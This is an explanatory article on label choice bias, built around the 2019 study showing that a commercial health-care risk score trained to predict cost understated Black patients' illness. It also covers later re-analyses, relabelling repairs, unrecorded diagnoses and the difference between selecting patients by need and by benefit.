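# Label choice bias: how predicting cost instead of illness built racial bias into a health algorithm

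## The risk score and what the 2019 study found

Label choice bias arises when developers train a prediction algorithm on a recorded variable that stands in for what they want to know, and the stand-in falls short more for some groups of people than for others. A well-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to identify patients who need extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) showed that one widely used product gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients. The product predicted what a patient would cost, and American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

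### Care management and its scarce places

About 5% of the US population accounts for half of medical spending each year, according to *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016), a study of a large health care network in eastern Massachusetts. About a third of these people, often those with several chronic illnesses, stay expensive the following year. High-risk care management is a programme that gives patients like them, with complex needs, extra nursing, extra appointments and someone to coordinate their care.

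*Caring for High-Need, High-Cost Patients* (Hong, Siegel and Ferris, 2014) compared 18 such programmes and described how they usually work. A care manager, typically a nurse, assesses the patient, agrees a plan with the patient and family, and then contacts the patient weekly to monthly, mostly by telephone. The manager works with the patient's regular doctor, makes sure that specialists share information, and tries to catch worsening health before it leads to an emergency visit or a hospital stay. Pharmacists, social workers and mental health staff often share the work.

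This labour is expensive, so places are few. Caseloads in the 18 programmes ranged from 25 to 500 patients per manager or team. A large health system has tens of thousands of primary care patients to choose from, so it needs a way to rank them.

The benefit of a place in one of these programmes is less settled than the 2019 paper implied. Obermeyer and colleagues described the programmes as widely considered effective, both for patients' outcomes and for costs. Five years earlier, Hong and colleagues had found only scant evidence that they reduce overall costs, though many improved quality or cut hospital use. *Managing high-risk patients* reports that an outside evaluation credited the programme at Massachusetts General Hospital with net savings of 7%. In 2020, a randomised trial of a prominent programme in Camden, New Jersey, found no significant effect on readmissions in the 180 days after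 discharge. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023) discusses that result alongside other trials, some with positive results and some with null results. Patients passed over because of their scores lost a chance at extra attention, but whether their health suffered as a result depends on how well the local programme worked.

### How the hospital used the score

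Ideally, a health system would give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most. Estimating that benefit is a hard causal problem because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. They then only have to predict need, and algorithms are good at prediction.

Developers train such a predictor on past records and choose a label (also called a target), the recorded variable that the algorithm learns to predict. Here the label was a patient's total medical cost over a year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers excluded race. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score for each year, which the hospital read as a percentile. A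 patient at the 97th percentile has a higher predicted cost than about 97% of the others. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), the study's lead author, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said cost is appealing because it summarizes a person's needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and doesn't need cleaning.

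Obermeyer and colleagues studied the score at one large academic hospital, which they did not name. The hospital generated scores for its patients during the programme's enrolment period and applied two cut-offs:

- At the 97th percentile and above, the system automatically identified the patient for enrolment.
- From the 55th percentile up, it referred the patient to their primary care doctor, who received background from the medical record and the claims and had to consider whether the programme would help.

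Patients below the 55th percentile got neither. Beyond the score, enrollment depended largely on doctors and on administrative rules about where a patient's practice was, whether they lived in a nursing home, and whether their insurance had lapsed. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the observations, while about 3% scored above the upper cut-off.

The Massachusetts study describes such a review in a setting that also started from predicted cost. An algorithm flagged 12% of 63,629 Medicare patients. Among the patients who reached the review stage, doctors agreed that 86.3% were at high risk, and they referred 77.2% of that group to care management. Referral rates ranged from 18% to 96% across practices. The doctors used their own judgement, but only on patients the algorithm had already selected.

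### The patients and the data

The study covered all of the hospital's primary care patients in risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. Under these contracts, a provider takes on some of the financial risk for its patients' overall costs, which gives it a reason to run care management. The main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Many appeared in more than one year, so Obermeyer and colleagues counted patient-years (one patient observed for one calendar year). There were 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. The average age was 50.9, and 63% were women.

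Every patient had insurance, so a lack of cover could not explain a gap between Black and White patients. Commercial policies covered 71.2% of patients, and Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves older people, covered the other 28.8%. Patients reported their own race to the hospital. The Black group included anyone who identified as Black, and the White group included only people who reported no other race or ethnicity. The groups therefore did not overlap, but comparing them cannot show how results differ for people with mixed identities. White patients outnumbered Black patients by about seven to one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that this imbalance was not a problem because it reflects the data that exist.

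The study was unusual because the researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later medical histories. Companies usually keep algorithms of this scale secret, so outside researchers have to probe them with test cases or compare results from a distance. They can document a disparity with these methods, but they can only guess at its cause. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier conference abstract of the work, also emphasised that access to the label let the researchers trace the bias to the quantity that the algorithm optimised. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. Privacy law prevented them from releasing the patient records, so they released their code with a synthetic dataset.

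### Equal scores, unequal health

To call a score biased, one needs a standard. The study used calibration across groups, which holds when people with the same score have, on average, the same outcome whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with R for the risk score, Y for the outcome, and B and W for Black and White patients:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

The left side is the average outcome among White patients with a given score, and the right side is the average among Black patients with that score. If the two sides differ, the same score corresponds to a different expected outcome for each group.

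Other standards include selecting the same share of each group and giving the same average score to people with the same eventual outcome. Paulus and Kent, who reviewed such criteria for health care, show that the criteria are mutually incompatible, so an auditor has to choose. Calibration fits this case because the hospital treated patients with equal scores alike, so those patients should have been alike in whatever the programme was meant to address.

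Because the algorithm predicted cost instead of illness, Black patients had only slightly higher risk scores than White patients on average, although they were much sicker. They averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions (long-term illnesses active in the patient's record that year), nearly 60% more than the White patients' 1.20. Their average risk score was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for White patients. An auditor who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who scored above the 97th percentile.

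The formula does not specify Y, and the researchers used two outcomes for it. They first used health, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, and then cost, which is what the algorithm predicted.

| Patients with the same risk score | Black patients | White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26.3% |
| Medical cost in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3.0% |
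| Medical cost in the predicted year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4.4% |

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs at every level of the score, and the small differences in the table tend towards slightly higher costs for Black patients. But the score failed as a measure of health. At the threshold where the hospital began to identify patients automatically, Black patients had on average one more chronic illness than White patients with the same score.

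Diagnosis counts include only the illnesses that doctors have found and recorded, so the team also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings) was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using clinical trials and long-term studies of other patients, the researchers estimated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. They did not count deaths at the hospital.

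The hospital gave places in the programme according to the score. If the programme had quickly improved the health of people who enrolled, the health measures would have been a poor test of the score's accuracy. The researchers ran several checks for this and found no sign of an effect large enough to matter.

### Swapping patients across the cut-off

To show how a gap of one chronic illness affects who gets help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme in which patients at the cutoff for admission were equally sick regardless of race.

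The simulation sets a fixed cut-off, say the 97th percentile, and compares the active chronic conditions of a White patient above it and a Black patient below it. If the White patient has three and the Black patient has five, for example, the Black patient takes the White patient's place on the list, so the number of places stays the same. The simulation repeats the exchange with further pairs until, according to the plain-language account by the study's funder, NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, "the marginal patient was equally healthy".

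At the 97th percentile, these exchanges raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The share rose at every cut-off above the 50th percentile.

This became the study's most striking number, and it is easy to misread. The simulation compares patients by their actual health in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no algorithm could have known in advance. It therefore shows how much the list would change if the gap were removed entirely. A real replacement should not be expected to achieve all of that change, and the predictors the team later trained on other labels fell well short. The simulation also only replaced White patients with Black patients. A very sick White patient below the cut-off stayed there, so the simulated list is not simply a list of the sickest people.

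The percentages come from a simulation of patients whom the system identified automatically, before any input from doctors or checks against eligibility rules. They do not show who joined the programme, although the paper's abstract uses the phrase "receiving additional help". Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black.

### One hospital and 200 million people

Health systems and insurers apply tools of this general class to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates that Obermeyer and colleagues cite. The product they examined guides decisions for over 70 million, according to *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions*. Obermeyer gave the same figure in a 2021 talk, which Healthcare Innovation reported in *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. The team compared health with risk scores for 49,618 patients, all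 at one hospital.

Later writers have conflated these. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025), a paper on the governance of medical AI, says the study showed racial disparities in "the program enrolment of over 200 million individuals annually". But the 200 million are people screened by some tool, and only a small fraction of them ever enrol. The study did not measure disparities among the 200 million.

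There is still good reason to expect a similar gap elsewhere. Other developers commonly predict cost too, and researchers had documented lower spending nationally on Black patients at the same level of illness for at least two decades. The manufacturer also reproduced the main result on its own national data. But the 26.3% and 46.5% figures come from one hospital's patients and cut-off, so a health system with a different population or product would have to measure the size of its own gap.

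## Label choice bias: definition, mechanism and limits of the concept

The hospital's score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so the gap in health between the two groups at the same score came from using cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues called this label choice bias. Researchers have since defined and tested it in two ways, each suited to a different question.

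### Two definitions and two tests

The 2019 paper defined the bias as the difference between an optimal prediction, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of an algorithm trained on an observed label. Its test used only observable quantities. The researchers trained algorithms on different labels, took the same number of patients from the top of each ranking, and compared the share who were Black:

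P(B | R > t) = P(B | R′ > t)

Here R and R′ are the scores from two algorithms, t is the cut-off, and each side is the probability that a patient above the cut-off is Black. If the two sides differ, the choice of label changes who gets help. This probability differed almost twofold between a cost label and a label based on chronic conditions.

The equation treats both labels alike, so it cannot show which is right. A label might select more Black patients because it tracks illness better, or because it overstates their needs. If both labels understated Black patients' needs to the same degree, the equation would not detect the bias.

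Label choice bias arises when the target an algorithm is trained to predict is a biased stand-in for the target it should predict, given the decision it informs. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations and regulators, calls these the actual target and the ideal target, and asks users to write down both. To test for the bias, an auditor checks the algorithm's calibration across groups, using the ideal target as the outcome.

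This test can show which group a label disadvantages, but only after someone has chosen an ideal target and found data to measure it. Hospital databases don't record health need directly. The researchers acknowledged that even their condition counts and laboratory measures carry some bias, because patients have to see a clinician to be diagnosed or tested. If Black patients' illnesses go unrecorded more often, the condition count understates the racial gap in illness.

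An imperfect label produces this bias only if its errors affect some groups more than others. Another example in the guide is a clinic that predicts missed appointments. The clinic wants to know who will choose not to come, but its records include every absence, even when the patient could not get there. Patients without reliable transport will therefore look less committed than they are.

### How lower spending becomes a lower score

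Black patients at the hospital cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, however, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The difference was $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific illnesses constant instead of the number, so the mix of illnesses explains only part of it. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

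The study did not measure what caused this difference, but it suggested several possible causes based on earlier research. Poverty makes care harder to get, even for people with insurance, because they may live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or the doctor-patient relationship. In an Oakland trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less, and that some doctors judge Black patients' pain tolerance differently.

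An invented example shows how such a difference affects the score. Suppose the health system spends $2,500 a year per condition on patients in group W and $2,000 on patients in group B. Conditions and spending stay the same from year to year, so last year's spending predicts this year's perfectly. The algorithm uses last year's spending but not group membership.

Suppose two patients each have a score of $10,000, but the patient from W has four conditions and the patient from B has five. If the programme admits patients at that score, the patient from B must have one more condition than the patient from W to get in, even though the algorithm has predicted cost correctly.

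The same reasoning works without the convenient numbers. Let H be a patient's number of conditions and C the patient's cost. Choose any fixed cost per condition, k, and define the shortfall S as what the patient would have cost at that rate minus the actual cost:

S = kH − C

It follows that H = (C + S) / k. Averaging among patients with the same score R, separately in each group, and subtracting gives:

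E[H | R, B] − E[H | R, W] = (E[S | R, B] − E[S | R, W]) / k + (E[C | R, B] − E[C | R, W]) / k

The left side is the health gap at that score. If cost is calibrated across groups, the last term is zero, and the health gap equals the difference between the groups' average shortfalls, divided by k. In the invented example, with k at $2,500, the shortfall is zero for W and $2,500 for B, so the gap is one condition. Setting k at $2,000 gives the same gap.

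The formula is an accounting identity, so it cannot explain why a shortfall exists. It shows that calibrated cost predictions leave a health gap exactly where the average shortfall differs between groups. The $1,801 difference cannot go straight into the formula, because it is between patients with equal numbers of conditions, while the formula applies to patients with equal scores.

The last term matters when the score is not calibrated for cost. If Black patients at a given score go on to cost less than White patients, the model has overpredicted their costs relative to those of White patients. That error moves Black patients up the ranking and offsets part of the health gap.

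### Other sources of bias

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. It has the right target but performs poorly on Black patients, probably because its developers trained its algorithm mainly on White patients, according to Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues. An accuracy check by race can find that fault, and more representative data can repair it. Neither would have helped with the cost score, which predicted spending instead of illness. More records from Black patients would only have made its estimates of their lower spending more precise.

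Random errors in a label also have different effects from systematic ones. If clerks mistyped costs upwards as often as downwards for all patients, the records would be noisier, but neither group's average would change. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding information to a model generally still improves its predictions of the true outcome when the label differs from that outcome only by independent noise, but this improvement is not assured when the error is systematic.

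The bias also does not depend on using race as an input. The developers excluded race, but the algorithm could still predict Black patients' lower spending from the other inputs. Adding race can make the bias worse. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained cost models on the synthetic dataset that accompanied the 2019 study. Without race as an input, Black patients had lower costs and more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Adding race evened out the costs at the 55th percentile, the cut-off for a doctor's review, but widened the gap in conditions. The identity above explains this pattern. The first model overestimated Black patients' costs relative to White patients', which raised their scores, and adding race removed that error.

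A gap between groups can also combine two problems that need different repairs. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score in the synthetic data into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The score looked accurate overall, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But when the researchers grouped patients with similar medical histories, they found that it predicted 0.78 too few conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the sample.

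That error affected both races, but 49% of Black patient-years fell in this group, compared with 33% of White ones. Within the group, the score also understated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibrating the score for the sickest patients could correct the shared error but would not remove the difference between similar Black and White patients. The label contributed to that difference. When the team fitted two models that differed only in their label, the overall racial gap was 0.47 conditions larger in the cost model. These figures describe the synthetic records, which only approximate the hospital's patients.

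### Measurement and problem formulation

The concept belongs to a wider literature on how developers turn a goal into something a model can predict. An employer looking for "good" sales staff, for example, may choose to predict sales figures because they are easy to monitor. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied this process during six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They found that the team negotiated what to predict throughout the project and rarely weighed ethical considerations explicitly. They argued that the fairness of a project often depends as much on this choice as on any property of the finished model.

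*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats the same step as measurement. Need is a construct, something researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Social scientists test such an inference by asking whether the measure captures the whole construct and whether it picks up anything else. Cost fails because it reflects access to care as well as health. The paper also asks whether predicted cost tracks a relevant outcome outside the model, and the unequal health of patients with equal predicted costs is evidence against this.

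Mhasawade and colleagues gave a stricter statistical definition. It starts from the best possible prediction of the proxy, which uses group membership along with all other available information. The proxy is biased if people in different groups with the same prediction still differ on the true outcome. Because the definition assumes the best possible model, it separates a bad label from bad modelling. They attributed the bias to group membership affecting the proxy by some route that does not pass through the true outcome. In this case, race affects cost through access and treatment as well as through illness.

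The hospital's cost figures could be entirely correct as records of spending and still mislead anyone who read them as records of need, so cleaning them would not have helped. The term "measurement bias" can obscure this because it can suggest that somebody recorded the data wrongly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites the 2019 study in a passage on underdiagnosis, a different problem in which the records are incomplete.

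### Why accuracy checks miss it

Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training. Those records carry the same label, so the test measures how well the model predicts cost, not whether cost was the right thing to predict. Passi and Barocas made the general point that when training and test data share the same labelling error, nobody can tell from those data when the model is wrong.

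The industry's benchmark had this weakness too. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used risk algorithms, including the one at the hospital, and judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. An algorithm that ranked patients' needs better but predicted their costs less accurately would have scored worse.

More elaborate tests can help, but they have limits. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposed checking whether an algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes better than something it should not be predicting, such as race. This test is useful when nobody can observe the ideal target. But a cost score could understate Black patients' needs without predicting race well, and so pass the test. Mhasawade and colleagues' method requires at least one unbiased proxy for comparison. They treated chronic conditions as that proxy,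 a stronger assumption than Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues were willing to make.

### Changing the inputs while keeping the label

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues advised auditors to focus on the target rather than the variables used to predict it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that this advice goes too far, because the choice of inputs also matters when the label is biased.

Their theorem compares two models trained on a proxy Y′ in place of the true outcome Y. The smaller model uses features X, and the larger one also uses Z. The measure of error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome. With Ŷ for the larger model's prediction:

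error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The two variance terms together give the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The covariance shows whether, among people with the same X, the larger model's predictions rise and fall with the true outcome. If this covariance is zero or negative on average, adding Z either leaves the predictions unchanged or makes them worse at predicting the true outcome.

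The condition is simpler for a single feature that enters the larger model linearly. The feature is better left out if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

Two patients can have the same diagnoses and test results but different costs last year. The one with higher costs will probably have higher costs next year too. If the extra spending came from easier access to doctors, it doesn't indicate worse health. In that case, using past spending makes a model better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

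The team tried this on the synthetic care-management data with two models that both predicted cost. The larger model had 150 predictors, and the smaller kept the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic variables. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping past costs, because the demographic variables were removed at the same time.

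The result is compatible with the identity because the inputs determine which patients get the same score, and therefore how far the average shortfalls differ between groups at that score. Developers who have no better label can still reduce the bias by choosing inputs carefully, but they need to know something about how each input relates to the true outcome, which they cannot observe.

### A cost model with no measured gap

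*Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) seems to contradict the 2019 finding. It tested two models that predict cost and found no racial gap in chronic conditions among patients with equal scores. Both authors worked for Milliman, the actuarial firm that sells the models and therefore had a commercial interest in the result.

Milliman used two models to score Medicare patients on their 2016 claims, then counted their chronic conditions in 2017. The main comparison matched 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of one model's scores, Black patients averaged 21.5 conditions and White patients averaged 21.7. In the other model's top 3%, both groups averaged 22.1. These counts are far higher than the hospital's because Milliman defined and counted conditions differently.

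Rode and Leida credited the design of the models. Neither model used a patient's prior cost as an input, and both made limited use of procedure codes, which reflect how doctors treated a patient as well as how ill the patient was. The inputs also included whether a diagnosis came from an emergency department, a hospital stay or an office visit. The theorem makes the explanation about prior cost plausible, but Rode and Leida offered all these explanations as hypotheses and did not compare their models with a version that included prior cost.

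Their own figures suggest another explanation. In the age-matched sample, Black patients cost more than White patients ($978 a month against $915), with almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 against 9.3). At the hospital, Black patients had cost less than White patients at equal levels of illness. If the Medicare sample lacked that gap, a model predicting cost could not have reproduced it, whatever its inputs.

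The shortfall may also have existed but gone undetected, because Rode and Leida counted conditions from diagnosis codes in insurance claims and had no laboratory results to check them against. A patient who does not see a doctor generates neither a cost nor a diagnosis, so low access to care makes that patient look both inexpensive and healthy. Rode and Leida acknowledged that their analysis misses unrecorded diagnoses, which could be another source of bias if they are more common in one group.

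The Milliman test is therefore good evidence that a cost label does not produce a measurable gap in every population, but weak evidence that leaving out prior cost removes the gap where Black patients receive less care for the same illness. Testing that would require running the same model with and without prior cost in such a population, and measuring health with something other than claims data.

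## What changing the label repaired and what it left open

Leaving out past costs can reduce the bias of a model that still predicts cost, but predicting something else is a more direct repair. Obermeyer and colleagues tried this on the hospital's records. They trained three models the same way, without race as an input, on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost in the coming year, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year.

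The researchers then calculated how much of the sample's cost and illness came from patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

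Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. That group also accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost and about 40% more of the illness than before.

Obermeyer and colleagues stressed how similarly the models performed. On each of the three outcomes, the best and worst models were 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points apart, while the Black share varied by 12.6 points. An insurer that wants to find its most expensive patients might not consider a loss of 4.4 points small. But finding them saves money only if the programme can lower their costs. Care management is meant mainly to prevent emergency visits and hospital stays, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. By that standard, the switch to chronic conditions made almost no difference, because the share of avoidable costs captured fell only from 18.7% to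 18.2%, which chance could explain.

The patients selected by the avoidable-cost model accounted for more of the avoidable costs, and more of the illness, than those selected by the total-cost model. A hospital that cared only about preventing emergencies would therefore have had a reason to drop the total-cost label, even without considering race. Black patients made up a larger share of those selected by the avoidable-cost model, probably because of how patients reached care. Black patients averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, against 0.19 for White patients, but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94).

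### Why retraining did not reach 46.5%

The paper's abstract gives 46.5% as the Black share once the disparity is remedied. That figure comes from the swap simulation, which used patients' actual later health. The model trained on chronic conditions had to predict that health, and reached 26.7%. A reader could easily attribute the 46.5% to a retrained model, especially since the editors of Science added a summary in which changing the label "eliminates the racial bias".

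The starting figures also differ. The commercial score, which the manufacturer trained on national data, gave 17.7%, while the team's own cost model, trained on the hospital's data, gave 14.1%. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% measures the effect of the label, because the models behind those two figures share their data and method.

Since the Black share alone cannot show whether patients with equal new scores were equally ill, the manufacturer's data offer a more direct test.

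### The manufacturer's replication

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

The researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model, including its sample, inputs and training process. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same risk score, fell by 84% to 7,758.

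This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, because only the label changed and the dataset had about 75 times as many patients as the hospital's. But the 84% covers the whole range of scores, and the paper does not report a separate figure for the highest scores, from which programmes choose their patients. It also does not give the number of Black patients, so readers cannot calculate a gap per person. The comparison also favours the new model, because the gap was measured in chronic conditions and the new label included predicted health. Laboratory results, which the team had used at the hospital, would have been a more independent check.

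Keeping cost in the index probably brought back some of the original bias. It also suited health systems that want care management to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable without new statistical techniques, although finding a better label takes knowledge of the field and repeated experiments. They planned to work unpaid with the company to develop a broader predictor of health for a future version of the product.

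### A re-analysis of the synthetic records

In November 2026, Modenesi and colleagues used the study's synthetic records to examine the commercial score as a prediction of chronic conditions. They estimated that it understated the number of conditions by 0.65 more per patient-year for Black patients than for White patients.

The team compared two models that differed only in their label: one predicted cost and the other predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model still understated Black patients' conditions by 0.13 more than White patients' (95% interval 0.01 to 0.25). The cost model's gap was 0.47 larger, or about 0.60, so changing the label removed almost four-fifths of the gap. That is close to the manufacturer's 84%, though the populations and measures differ. The team detected no racial gap in the chronic-conditions model's predictions within any of its groups of patients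 with similar medical histories.

The cost label also created a gap between women and men that an audit by race alone would have missed. The cost model overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, probably because women in these records cost more than men with the same number of conditions. The team did not find this gap with the health label.

The 48,784 synthetic patient-years are not grouped by patient, and the intervals leave out the uncertainty from sampling the original patients. A gap as small as 0.13 might therefore not exist in the real records.

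### Illness that nobody recorded

A model trained on recorded conditions inherits the gaps in those records. Suppose that a patient's true number of conditions, H, is the number on record, N, plus the number that no doctor has found, U. Among patients with the same score R, the gap in true illness is:

E[H | R, B] − E[H | R, W] = (E[N | R, B] − E[N | R, W]) + (E[U | R, B] − E[U | R, W])

If the model is calibrated across groups for recorded conditions, the difference in N is zero. The difference in U remains, and training on more records of the same kind will not remove it.

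Nobody has measured U at the hospital, but Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. The new label may therefore still understate their needs, though probably by much less than cost did.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues list diagnosis codes among the risky labels. A developer who uses them to predict the onset of a disease usually ends up predicting whether a doctor will bill an insurer for it, and that also depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing practices and the patient's insurance.

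In the re-analysis, the commercial score overpredicted most for patients who had no routine laboratory tests but relatively high past costs. It predicted 0.92 conditions for them, while doctors had recorded 0.20. These patients may have been healthy, but some may have had illnesses that nobody had tested for.

One organisation that worked with Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with diabetes and high blood sugar, including those who had not been tested. A model trained on all patients would have treated the untested ones as if their blood sugar were normal. The organisation trained its model only on tested patients, applied it to the others, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest predictions. In the preliminary results, these were disproportionately patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The approach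 assumes that untested patients resemble tested patients with similar records, which the organisation can check using results from the kits.

### Need and benefit

Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most from the programme. If that is wrong, even a perfect measure of illness would not identify the patients who would gain most from a place in it.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish selecting people by need from selecting them by benefit. Let Y(0) be the number of hospital stays a patient would have without the programme, Y(1) the number with it, and X what the hospital knows about the patient. For a suitable cut-off t in each case, the rules are:

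Select by need: E[Y(0) | X] > t

Select by benefit: E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

Suppose one patient would have four hospital stays with or without help, while help would reduce another patient's stays from two to one. The first rule ranks the patient with four stays higher, although only the other patient would benefit. Liu and colleagues accept that a health system may want to serve the neediest people for its own sake, but they argue that it should make this choice openly and investigate how closely benefit follows need.

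Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, tested whether the Camden programme helped some very needy patients. They randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to usual care or to the programme, in which nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. All 800 had been in hospital at least once in the previous six months, had at least two chronic conditions, and faced further difficulties such as homelessness, drug use or a lack of social support. The eligible group made up less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of the city's hospital spending.

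Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group had returned to hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a reduction of about 6 percentage points to an increase of nearly 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. Admissions in the programme group fell by 38 percentage points after enrolment, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have been misleading, because patients selected at an unusually bad time tend to improve anyway.

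The trial did not include healthier patients, so it cannot show whether they would have benefited more or less, but it does show that great need does not guarantee benefit. One possible reason is that the patients' difficulties made the programme hard to deliver. The Coalition aimed to visit patients within five days of their return home and get them to a doctor within seven, but it met both goals for only 28% of them. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, a systematic review, attributes such delays to patients' unstable housing, lack of telephones and behavioural health problems, and to a shortage of appointments.

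In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, researchers from the Camden Coalition and Kaiser Permanente later looked for patients who had benefited. They used information from before random assignment to predict who would engage with the programme, and applied the same model to both groups. Among the 156 patients most likely to engage, 19.0% of the programme group returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of the control group. Within 180 days, 53.2% and 66.2% had returned, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers examined several outcomes and many cut-offs, so a new trial would have to confirm the benefit.

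The patients most likely to engage had more kidney disease than the full sample (about 52% compared with 32%) but fewer recent admissions (an average of 2.0 compared with 2.7). A label based on chronic illness might therefore identify them more easily than one based on hospital use. But selecting directly for engagement could introduce its own bias. Housing and arrest history were among the strongest predictors of engagement, and as the researchers narrowed the sample to the 20% most likely to engage, the share of homeless patients fell from 9.8% to 3.8% and the share of Black patients from 54.6% to 44.9%. A programme that ranked patients this way could exclude people because it had failed to reach others like them.

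A different programme had better results. In a randomised trial of 550 adults, Carter, Hassan and colleagues (2021) found that patients with a community health worker were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days (*Effect of Community Health Workers on 30-Day Hospital Readmissions*). In a later subgroup analysis, the effect was significant for patients who left hospital for short-term rehabilitation but not for those who went home. Benefit may therefore depend on circumstances that a count of illnesses doesn't capture.

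### Outcomes that past treatment has changed

Past care can also distort a label. If the programme kept some patients out of hospital, their records make them look less needy than they would have been without it. Let Y be the recorded number of hospital stays, and let T = 1 mean that the patient was in the programme:

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] − P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X, T = 1]

The last term is the share of similar patients who received help, multiplied by the average number of stays the help prevented. If 30% of them received help and each avoided one stay, the recorded average understates need by 0.3 stays. A model trained on these records would rank such patients too low because the programme had prevented some of their stays.

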